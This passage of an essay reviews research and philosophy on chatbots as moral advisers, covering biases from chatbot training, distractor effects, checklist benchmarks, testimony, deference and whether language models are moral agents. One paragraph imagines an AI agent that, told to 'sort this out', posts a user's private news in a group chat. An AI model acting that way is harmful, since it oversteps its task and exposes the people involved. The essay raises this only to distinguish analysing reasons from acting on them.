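These biases seem to come from training models to be chatbots. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict the next word showed neither bias strongly, and neither did a version that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both. If the biases had been copied from human writing, the first version should have had them. Maier attributes them to the effort to make models behave as companies and users think a good chatbot should. People who rate replies during post-training may prefer a cautious "no", even where the reasons favour "yes".

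### Foul smells and picnics

Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they hear a lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in models. They took moral questions from three existing collections, placed irrelevant short stories and pictures before them, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Some of the stories and pictures were pleasant (a picnic), some neutral (getting ready for work) and some unpleasant (a foul smell).

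On dilemmas without a clear answer, the stories moved the models' answer probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Unpleasant stories also affected easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In those cases, they lowered the small 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model's probability of choosing the rule-following option by an average of 30 points. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce these effects.

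The 30-point figure compares an unpleasant story with no story at all, so it does not isolate the effect of unpleasantness. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by at most 9 points in these easy cases, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story. In another collection, where models judged other people's behaviour, the emotional content clearly affected one small model, Gemma 3, whose probability of calling an action wrong was 53 points higher with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones.

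A shift in probability does not always change the answer. If the probability of "help" falls from 95% to 65%, "help" is still the most likely choice. Some models may also have predicted what the user would do instead of judging what they should do. One Qwen3 reasoning trace mentions that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which is relevant only to the prediction.

Three of the four models in the main experiments were small, with three or four billion parameters. The effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large one, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results extend to more powerful models. Even so, the study shows that a model can produce sensible verdicts on clean cases while something other than the moral reasons influences them. Oh and Demberg's finding that relabelling the options can change a verdict also suggests such an influence.

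### Marking models against experts' checklists

Researchers can examine a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, to write checklists for 1,000 dilemmas. Each checklist has at least 20 criteria, weighted from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically damaging one. For the cheating-partner case, an expert might give +3 for considering the friend's interest in knowing, +2 for asking how sure the user is, +1 for mentioning the boyfriend's side, and −3 for advising the user to read his messages. A reply that covers the first two points, omits the third and avoids the fourth gets 8 of the 9 available points (89%), because avoiding the −3 item earns 3 points.

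Another language model marks the reasoning traces. The results were mediocre. Traces from 14 models satisfied 72% to 86% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 27% to 65% of those about logical process, which cover how a response weighs considerations against each other. Skill in mathematics or programming did not predict a model's score. Zhu and Lazar (2026) rescored the final answers of 13 models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and found scores from 63% to 75%. The philosopher Seth Lazar, writing separately, puts the best models at around 60% to 70%.

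Whether 70% is a poor result depends on what a good human answer would score. Zhu and Lazar object that nobody knows, because the experts wrote checklists while the models wrote analyses. But to test their checklists, Chiu and colleagues did have experts write careful analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the cases, and two sets of these scored 0.53 and 0.55. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as their description implies, the experts did worse than all 13 models in the rescoring. But the formula they print subtracts points for unmet criteria, so scores run from −1 to 1. On that reading, the experts earned about 77% of the points, slightly more than the best model. On either reading, the experts scored well below 100%, so a perfect score is not a reasonable human standard.

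Zhu and Lazar then asked each model to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. They used the benchmark's automated marker to measure how much of the experts' checklist for each dilemma appeared in the model's.

| Model | Experts' points covered in its free answer | Experts' points covered in its own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
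| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' checklists also included many points missing from the experts' checklists. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify far more of what matters in these cases than their free-form answers show. An adviser may leave out a consideration because they judged it unimportant or wanted to keep the reply short.

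The lower rows of the table weaken this conclusion. A short story could shift Llama 3.2 3B's choices in easy cases by 30 points, yet the model covers almost as much of the experts' checklists as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B covers more. Either small models are nearly as good at moral analysis as the largest ones, or listing considerations is too easy to distinguish good analysts from mediocre ones. A long list of standard concerns, such as honesty, harm, autonomy and trust, will match many points on the checklist for almost any dilemma. The free answers separate the models much better.

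Zhu and Lazar finished by revising the experts' checklists. The benchmark's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet, and GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as too specific. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, for example because they demanded particular phrasing. But others required a response to identify a consideration and explain how it affects the conclusion. If "weighs the friend's interest in knowing against the chance that the user was mistaken" becomes "considers the friend's interest in knowing", more answers will pass, but the criterion no longer tests whether they weigh the two considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for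 it.

### Finding what matters among details

A checklist tests whether a response covers the right points in a case already stripped of irrelevant details. Real users include such details, so someone asking about the cheating partner might describe the restaurant, the weather and an argument with their own sister before mentioning that the friend is pregnant.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on this difficulty in 2025. In each, six models and members of the public analysed twelve cases in stages, from identifying the morally relevant features to reaching a conclusion. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of analyses without knowing who or what had written them. In the first experiment, which used published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public at any stage, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. The comparison favoured the public, because the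 researchers chose the best of four to six human responses for each case but used each model's first.

The second experiment used new cases, based on unpublished stories, with irrelevant details mixed in and morally loaded words removed. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features, and none did better. To judge the size of the change, one needs the Bradley-Terry model that the researchers used, which gives each source a strength $\beta$ and sets the probability that source $a$ beats source $b$ at

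$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{\beta_a}}{e^{\beta_a} + e^{\beta_b}}$$

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed modestly from the public on this skill. With the public's strength set at 0, GPT-4o scored highest in the first experiment, at 0.33, which means that judges would prefer it to the public about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest in the second experiment, at −0.35, which means that judges would prefer it to the public about 41% of the time.

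The second experiment also changed several things at once, so the models may have struggled because of the extra details, because the loaded words were gone, or because the cases were new to them. If the cases' newness was the cause, that would be evidence of the facsimile problem. If the extra details were the cause, that would suggest the models are poor at selecting what matters. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public at any stage. They may have no advantage in such cases, or the judges may have been unable to recognise it.

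A larger study from the same research group had a more favourable result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history, or one of the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used, and asked again. Software scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, out of a maximum of 1. The average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86 between lists for the same case with and without the additions, and 0.57 to 0.69 between lists for unrelated cases. A very small model, included as a check, often scored no higher than that lower range, so the measure can detect failure.

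This is good evidence that the noise did not mislead the models, but similarity is a coarse measure. Suppose a model lists ten features each time. Nine match at 0.9, but the tenth, that the friend already knows, is missing from the second list, where its best match is only 0.6. The average falls from 0.90 to 0.87, although the missing fact should reverse the advice. The researchers note that a model producing the same generic list for every noisy version would also pass. The test covers only the irrelevant rows of the cheating-partner table. GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, which may have made the important features easy for models to spot.

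### Why the results seem to conflict

The two studies that used the picnic and foul-smell stories measured different things, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be correct. Shaw and colleagues recorded verdicts, and Kilov and colleagues recorded lists of relevant features. A model could list the friend's interest in knowing and the risk of a mistake for both stories, then recommend telling her after the picnic and keeping quiet after the foul smell. It would pass Kilov and colleagues' test and fail Shaw and colleagues'. Shaw and colleagues also tested mostly small models, while Kilov and colleagues tested large ones and had them reason at length before answering.

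Something similar explains why models scored 70% on the experts' checklists when asked to analyse a dilemma, but 89% when asked to list everything that a good analysis might contain. People who want advice usually get the first kind of answer. If it leaves out the decisive consideration, the advice is incomplete, even if the model could have named that consideration.

Part of the disagreement may be out of date, since larger and newer models did better in several of these studies. Lee and colleagues also found that prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, although sometimes by pushing them towards acting in both versions of a case. The newest models in the favourable studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have since had successors. The failures that Cheung and colleagues found in 2024-era models may have shrunk or disappeared,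 but testing which features a model lists cannot confirm that, because those failures were in the models' verdicts.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), Lazar is more confident, calling reasoning about single cases, at least in text, "either solved or solvable" and claiming that models are better than humans, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant features. The first claim is plausible for naming considerations in short written cases. The second goes further than the evidence from the only direct comparison with philosophers by Lazar's group, the 2025 experiment with added details. No model in that experiment did significantly better than the public, and the philosophers did about as well as the public.

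Competence in Haas and colleagues' sense requires a model's advice to depend on the right considerations as well as name them. A reply can mention the friend's false belief but recommend telling her for an unrelated reason, such as a learned preference for honesty in any question about couples. The favourable studies did not test for this by changing the belief and checking whether the advice changed.

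### Knowing the reasons and acting on them

Lazar also distinguishes analytical from practical competence, which limits the optimistic claim. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support, while practical competence is being disposed to take those actions. Each can occur without the other, just as Driver's expert analyst need not be an expert practitioner.

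The experiments described so far test models' analyses, or their verdicts about what to do in a described case. An AI agent with access to the user's messages could analyse the friend's privacy flawlessly and then, while carrying out a request to "sort this out", post the news in a group chat. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to establish whether models act on their conclusions, whether their judgements about many different cases fit together, and whether they can recognise that a rule is unjust and does not deserve compliance.

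Even models' skill at analysing written cases may not carry over to other settings. Lazar remarks that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. An agent that operates a robot or monitors a camera has to pick out the relevant facts from a stream of images, most of which show nothing morally relevant. According to Zhu and Lazar, an earlier study of first-person video found models far worse than people at recognising which norms applied. Lazar's group disputes that study's labels and has annotated 190 of its clips itself, but it has no human baseline and does not claim to have settled how well models do.

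Lazar expects analytical competence to help produce practical competence. Developers cannot write a rule for every situation an agent might meet, so the agent will need some ability to recognise reasons for itself, and further training could then teach it to act on those reasons. Lazar calls this a bet that might not pay off, and observes that people who want to behave more ethically do not usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do so.

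## Whether moral advice needs an adviser who can stand behind it

People who want help with a moral problem tend to ask an aunt who has been through something similar, or a friend whose judgement they respect, and rarely look for whoever knows the most theory. Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that they have good reason to do this, because the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it. If that is right, the separation argument leaves out part of what gives moral advice its force when it treats a chatbot's reply as content that anyone could have written.

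### Adam and the app

Sparrow, drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, Zack will most likely live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, but he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and is torn. A friend recommends an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam follows the app's recommendation and sleeps well that night.

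Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's thinking shallow. Nobody would say that of Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, or of Charles, who takes a noisy car to a reliable garage and follows the engineer's advice without further thought. If the advice is wrong, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they chose sensibly on the information they had. Adam cannot, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision, not the app's.

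Sparrow's explanation is that a mortgage calculation has the same answer whoever does it, whereas a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Adam's character and history are part of the problem he faces, and how he responds may change his relationships with the people around him. Adam can still get the answer wrong, so this does not make ethics a matter of opinion.

Sparrow accepts that Adam may ask for advice, and that some of it, such as a doctor's forecast of Zack's condition or an explanation of expected utility, would be equally useful from any source. But Sparrow argues that the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. Some people can "stand behind" their words because of how they have lived and how seriously they speak, while others who say the same thing have little to teach. A sentiment printed on a tea towel may be banal even though it would be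 profound from a moral exemplar. Machines have not lived such lives, and they lack the faces and voices that help listeners tell wisdom from glibness. Sparrow concludes that a machine can at most give moral advice in the way a book can.

The comparison with Brian and Charles shows that Adam remains responsible for what he does. But he would be just as responsible if he had followed a wise uncle's advice, and his responsibility would not make that advice any worse. Adam also seems shallow largely because he accepts the app's recommendation without thinking about it. If the app had set out its reasons and he had spent the night going through them, he would seem much less shallow.

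The adviser's life matters most when it serves as evidence. Suppose someone tells the user in the cheating-partner case, "I kept quiet about my best friend's husband, and she didn't speak to me for two years." A person who says this is probably reporting something that happened, but the same claim from a chatbot is false because the chatbot never had a best friend. Reports of real experience can be valuable. Scientific American describes an experiment in which students more accurately predicted how a speed date would go from another student's account of the experience than from a profile of the person they were about to meet. But experience alone does not make a good adviser. In another experiment the article describes, players of a word-search game did no better with advice from top scorers than with advice from low scorers.

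The point about faces and voices is weaker, since people also take moral guidance from letters, novels and newspaper columns. Sparrow could reply that readers know a person with a life wrote them. That may be true, but in that case a moral adviser needs to have a life and doesn't need a face or voice.

### Gogoshin's reply

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story to prompt the opposite intuition. Adam now has an AI companion, Hal, which has collected enough data on him to predict most of his choices. He is running out of time to decide about his father and considers flipping a coin, but finds that flippant. He would ask whoever knew his father best, but that is Adam himself, so he turns to Hal as the one who knows him best. Adam takes Hal's advice, which reflects his own values and history as well as his father's values, and accepts that he alone will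 be responsible for the outcome. Gogoshin thinks that this Adam does nothing to deserve criticism.

The new version shows that someone can consult a machine without avoiding a decision. It is less convincing as a defence of Hal's advice, because Hal's data mainly show what Adam would do, and Adam wants to know what he should do. Suppose Adam is inclined to keep his father alive out of guilt at having neglected him. Hal could predict this accurately without helping Adam judge whether guilt is a good reason. Gogoshin recognises part of this problem, noting that Hal may have no values of its own against which to measure Adam's, and that a good adviser should raise considerations Adam has missed.

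Gogoshin has a better answer to the remark about the tea towel. Someone can read a moral message on a tea towel without knowing anything about who put it there, think it over, and decide to apply it in their own relationships. They do not need the towel to have moral authority, because they have judged the message for themselves.

### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) develop a broader challenge that does not depend on wisdom or experience and applies to a chatbot's statements about medicine or train times as well as its moral advice. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that a claim gets its meaning from what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and not being aluminium, and owes others reasons if they challenge the claim. The commitments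 extend to action. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to leave, does not really grasp what the words mean.

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To assert something is to act. The speaker takes on a commitment to defend the claim and to accept what follows from it.
2. Only someone who can be held responsible can take on such a commitment.
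3. Machines cannot be held responsible for their outputs.
4. Machines therefore cannot assert anything, so their outputs are not testimony.
5. A machine's output therefore does not, by itself, give anyone a reason to believe or do anything. It can do so only if a person vouches for it.

Sparrow and Flenady defend the third step by arguing that nothing could count as a machine feeling remorse or suffering punishment. But they say that readers can accept the step on other grounds, and that most people who have considered the question do.

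Brandom's example of a parrot illustrates the difference between output and testimony. Someone has trained the parrot to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener who knows this can infer that something red is nearby, just as they could from a photocell. But the parrot has not claimed anything, so nobody can ask it to justify itself or object that it also called the thing green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks, in that they may match the facts but have no conceptual content.

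Unlike the parrot, a chatbot can produce reasons when asked. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that ChatGPT can sometimes "report" that red things are coloured and cannot also be green. But they argue that it cannot stop when a traffic light turns red, or be held responsible for failing to. The point about stopping is weak, because a driverless car can stop at a red light, so the argument depends on responsibility.

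A model can do some of what Brandom expects of a speaker. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tested models on the critical questions raised by their own moral arguments. They defended their verdicts well, and tended to qualify them instead of switching sides. But the same models had failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent when they acted as agents. The paper concludes that a model can defend a verdict without being able to keep it stable. A second run of a chatbot can recommend the opposite of the first without anyone having withdrawn anything, whereas a person who was committed to telling the friend would still be bound by that view the next day, and would owe an explanation if they changed their mind.

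### Thermometers, books and unsigned letters

Sparrow and Flenady argue that the fifth step doesn't rule out believing a thermometer, because people who rely on instruments are really relying on other people. A manufacturer or regulator has vouched for the thermometer, or its owner has watched it long enough to take responsibility for trusting it. If someone disputes a reading, replying that "the machine said so" is at best an excuse.

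Others allow machines a larger role. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss "quasi-testimony", the idea that devices can assert or testify under some conditions, although they differ from people in important ways. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people already treat AI systems as informants rather than mere sources of information like thermometers, and engage with what they say about facts and reasoning as testimony. This seems to describe people's behaviour accurately, but Sparrow and Flenady could reply that people are making a mistake.

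For moral verdicts, it matters more whether anyone is in a position to vouch for the machine. Sparrow and Flenady say that vouching usually requires a way to check its outputs against the facts. A thermometer's maker can compare its readings with those of other thermometers. A chatbot's developer could perhaps vouch that it seldom recommends anything nearly everyone condemns, but has no comparable way to check whether it is right about telling the friend. The testimony gap is therefore wider for contested moral verdicts than for temperatures or train times.

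Reference books are different because they have authors and editors who can correct mistakes and answer critics. The author of a book of case ethics asserts its claims, but none of the people whose writing was used to train a model ever asserted that this user should tell this friend. Sparrow's comparison of machine advice with a book therefore gives the advice rather too much credit.

An unsigned letter has an author, but the recipient cannot hold them accountable for the advice. The recipient has little reason to trust a letter that contains only the words "tell her". If the author also mentions that the friend is about to sign a lease with her boyfriend, the recipient can check whether that is true and think about why it matters. After that, they no longer need to know who wrote the letter.

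The same reply applies to chatbots, since a user can check an argument whoever or whatever produced it. Sparrow and Flenady can accept much of this, because they hold that a person can turn a machine's output into a reason by taking responsibility for it. A user who has worked through an argument can defend it as their own. Sparrow and Flenady might still insist that the output had no content until the user adopted it, but that makes little difference to the user, who can read it as ordinary English and see whether the conclusion follows.

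The reply applies only to the parts of the advice that a user can check. In the cheating-partner example, one of the chatbot's reasons was that the friend would feel doubly betrayed on learning later that the user had kept quiet. A user who knows the friend well can judge whether this prediction about the friend is plausible, but one who accepts it without doing so is relying on the chatbot's word.

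### Why trusting a moral claim seems worse than trusting a medical one

Moral deference is accepting a moral claim because someone else says so, without seeing the reasons for oneself. Philosophers disagree about whether it is objectionable. A patient who takes a pill because a doctor recommended it seems sensible, but someone who gives up meat only because a friend said that eating it is wrong seems to have missed the point.

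Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, explains that the debate is mainly about "pure" deference, in which the listener has the same non-moral facts as the speaker and relies on the speaker's moral judgement. Deference is impure when it rests on the speaker's better knowledge of non-moral facts. For example, if a reporter who witnessed a massacre says that the war is unjust, a listener may believe it because the reporter knows more about what happened.

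Pessimists think there is something wrong with pure moral deference. Fileva defends a moderate pessimism, on which people should normally do their own moral reasoning but may defer if they have a good enough reason. There is no such presumption for most other matters. For example, a diner who can work out the tip needs no special reason to let a friend do it.

Pessimists disagree about what explains the difference. Hills and others say that people who defer lack moral understanding, so they may know what is right without grasping why. Roger Crisp and Robert Howell appeal to virtue, saying that a wise person does not form moral beliefs by taking someone's word for them. Other philosophers point to the loss of autonomy. David Enoch, who is not a pessimist, suggests that people expect a moral judgement to come with an appropriate emotional response to what makes the act right or wrong.

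Fileva objects that all these explanations would also count against things most people accept. Someone may feel sure, without being able to say why, that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, and few philosophers object to their relying on this intuition. Someone can judge that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without being moved by it. A person who defers may still exercise some autonomy in choosing whom to trust.

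Fileva's own explanation is that, at least in the West, people regard working out what is right as a shared task, much like governing a democracy. Everyone has a duty to take part, because anyone's moral sense may pick up something that others have missed. By contrast, nobody expects physics to go better if everyone contributes. Fileva illustrates the duty with two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V* who obey the king but decline to judge whether their war is just. To do their part fully, they would have to make up their own minds, and object if they concluded that the war was unjust. She adds that some religious and traditional societies divide this work differently and encourage deference.

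Optimists think that moral deference can be perfectly acceptable. Linda Zagzebski defends deferring to a moral exemplar. Enoch argues that when the stakes are high, getting the answer right can matter more than whatever counts against deferring. Paulina Sliwa denies that morality is special, as do Daniel Groll and Jason Decker. In their view, someone who believes that burning cats for fun is wrong only because another person said so has a serious problem, but so does someone who believes that two plus two is four for the same reason. They see nothing wrong with relying on others for harder questions. Fileva replies that hard moral questions are among those where people most object to deference.

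The table applies these views to a chatbot that advises the user to tell the friend.

| View | A bare verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Deference leaves people without understanding | The user may do the right thing but cannot explain it or handle the next case | Useful if the user comes to see why they support telling her |
| Moral judgement should involve feeling | The user may act without any real concern for the friend | Useful if they help the user appreciate what she stands to lose |
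| Deference does not develop virtue | The user gets no practice in judging | Useful if the user still has some thinking to do |
| Deference reduces autonomy | The chatbot's conclusion takes the place of the user's own | The user can weigh and reject them |
| Moral reasoning is a shared task | One fewer person does their part | Useful, but people who all consult the same model may overlook the same things |
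| Deference is acceptable | Acceptable if the chatbot is more reliable than the user | Helpful but not essential |

Optimism offers the best defence of relying on a bare verdict, but an optimist still needs evidence that the adviser is reliable. Nobody has established that any model is reliable on contested questions, and some models' verdicts change with the wording of a question, which suggests that those models are not. An optimist and a pessimist should therefore both advise the user not to take a chatbot's word on a hard case. If a model turned out to be reliable, the optimist could recommend deferring to it, while most pessimists would still want the user to think the matter through.

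### What users do with the advice

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) investigated whether users adopt a chatbot's reasons or only its recommendation. They ran three studies with British participants, using everyday dilemmas such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding it could sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

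In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants were told it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The stated source made no significant difference to the answers, although participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable.

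The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's track record mattered. Participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. Landes and colleagues had set it up to give some people good advice and others useless advice. For example, it told one participant who asked about teammates who weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then received sensible-looking advice on a dilemma they had already answered. People changed their answers by an average of 18.5 points, and the quality of the chatbot's earlier advice made no significant difference to how much they changed them.

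This could mean that participants judged the advice on its merits, but they may also have deferred to anything that looked competent. They also thought less badly of the bad chatbot by the end, when its average quality rating, on a scale from −50 to 50, had risen from −33 after the useless advice to about 1 after the sensible advice.

The third study varied the reasons but kept the recommendation the same. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. One absurd reason for taking the $300 was that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated. The version without reasons included a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep it about as long as the others.

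Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Across those two groups, answers became 8.4 points more selfish on average. Absurd reasons backfired, moving answers about 7 points in the altruistic direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong, much as they might accept computer code that seems good enough to try.

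The evidence for deference is less decisive than this suggests. The group that got no reasons moved by about 7 points, so the group that got good reasons must have moved by about 10. Good reasons may therefore have had a small effect that the study could not reliably detect. Participants could also have thought of the obvious reason for the selfish option, an extra $100, on their own. But they reported that the reasoned advice raised more considerations that were new to them, and these should have made some difference if they had been weighing reasons carefully.

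*Justification optional* found a similar result with a more dramatic dilemma. American participants read advice for or against pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, then considered whether to push him. The advice came with or without an argument. The figures are in its preprint, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

| ChatGPT's advice | Approved after advice in favour | Approved after advice against |
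|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 percentage points with an argument and 54 without one. The advice came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, and the study took place in May 2023, when many people had little experience of chatbots. But participants treated advice attributed to a human adviser in much the same way, so the pattern may have more to do with how people take advice than with their views on AI. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that users underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them.

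Participants in these experiments could not argue with the advice meant to persuade them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from moral rules and the other from utilitarian principles. Participants answered the same dilemmas alone a week before the conversations and again two weeks after them. The researchers used these answers to calculate separate scores for rule-based and utilitarian inclinations.

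Each version strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other about the same. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting differences as a sign that people had internalised the principles. That is possible, but some may have remembered their answers, since the dilemmas were the same each time. Even if they did internalise the principles, a version of Fileva's worry remains. Two groups that began with similar inclinations ended up with different ones because of which chatbot they were assigned, so a single popular model could move many people in the same direction.

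### Advisers that inspire instead of command

If users tend to accept whatever looks good enough, developers could design moral advisers that make deference less likely. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish two ways of learning from someone. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she takes his word for it. Or he can point at the window, and she turns round and sees the rain for herself. They call the second way learning by inspiration, and it works even if the speaker is insincere. For example, Rahij likes to joke that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij's word was no evidence of the mistake, because he did not know about it and was not claiming that there was one.

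If a chatbot's output can prompt a user to notice something and check it, the chatbot does not have to believe or assert anything, which directly answers the testimony gap. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai therefore want artificial moral advisers to be "inspiration machines" rather than "authority machines". An authority machine might tell a diner to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza. They favour Socratic assistants like SocrAI over advisers that apply values the user has entered in advance, because the latter never give users a reason to question those values. The same criticism applies to Hal, whose advice reflects the values Adam already has.

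Asking questions is not enough, however, because a question such as "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an instruction. A plain statement can start someone thinking if they treat it as a suggestion to test. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that the user's attitude matters as much as the form of the output, and that the right attitude is hard to encourage because thinking through a moral problem is more tiring than taking advice. In the experiments on advice with and without reasons, adding good reasons to a recommendation did not reliably change how people responded to it, which suggests how hard encouraging that attitude may be. A chatbot that withheld its recommendation until the user had proposed an answer might do better, but those experiments did not test this.

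An inspiration machine also needs some credibility. Sonja usually laughs off Rahij's joke, but when Billy, a sincere colleague with extensive training in statistics, asks whether she ran the right tests, she has good reason to check. A user will likewise ignore a chatbot's questions unless they seem worth the effort of answering. Considering a question takes much less trust than accepting a verdict. A user who spends ten minutes considering whether the friend would want to know loses only that time if the question turns out to be beside the point.

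## What a system needs in order to be a moral agent

The testimony gap rests partly on the claim that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs. Sparrow and Flenady left open the grounds for accepting it. Keshet argues for the claim from what responsibility requires of anyone and how language models work. If the argument succeeds, no current language model is a moral agent, since a moral agent is by definition a being that others can hold responsible.

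### Commitments of one's own

The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that bears commitments.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
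5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

Deliberate deception illustrates the first premise. Someone who tells the friend "he was with me all evening" to protect the boyfriend has settled on a course of action, and the friend can blame them for it. Blame would be out of place for someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure, because they did not settle on doing so. The premise can also accommodate blame for forgetting an urgent message. Forgetting is not a commitment, but the person who forgot had usually taken on the task of delivering the message.

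The second premise relies on a technical term, intentionality, which is the property of being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog", the thought is about the dog and means something to the person who has it. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person who thinks there is a dog when there is none has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that shows 22°C in an 18°C room is faulty but has not made a mistake.

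Promises show why commitment might require states with intrinsic meaning. A person who intends to keep a promise thinks of a future action as something they are bound to do. Later they can tell whether they did it, and if they didn't, they can admit the failure or explain why they no longer felt bound. A device whose states mean something only to onlookers has no point of view from which to do any of this, even if it behaves as though it had promised.

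On the third premise, a person exercises free will by deliberating between competing reasons and acting on what they judge best. Their behaviour need not be unpredictable.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise. Keshet points out that training rewards a model for matching statistical regularities in text, not for grasping meaning or truth. John Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them, and Stevan Harnad asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could acquire meaning of their own. Training models on images and sound as well may not solve Harnad's problem. Keshet cites studies in which such models described things that were not there, because learned associations between words outweighed what the image or recording contained. On ownership, Keshet finds no unified perspective from which a model could endorse or disown an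 output.

Random sampling does not make a language model a moral agent, because randomness does not make anyone the author of a result. But this only defeats a poor argument for agency. An operator can switch the randomness off, and whether the model chooses anything is still an open question.

Keshet does not think reasoning models qualify either. Such a model may generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one, but it selects by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising the candidates as competing reasons.

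Fluent moral language is not enough to make a system a moral agent either. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them. Keshet holds that it can neither reconcile the two outputs nor treat either as binding. But a thoughtful person might also say both things. Promises matter, but someone who has promised to be at lunch should break the promise to take an injured stranger to hospital. A chatbot that sees both passages can often produce this reconciliation too. Keshet would call that more generated text, but then the case against the model no longer rests on the inconsistency, only on the claim that nothing it generates could express a commitment.

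### Three objections and the replies

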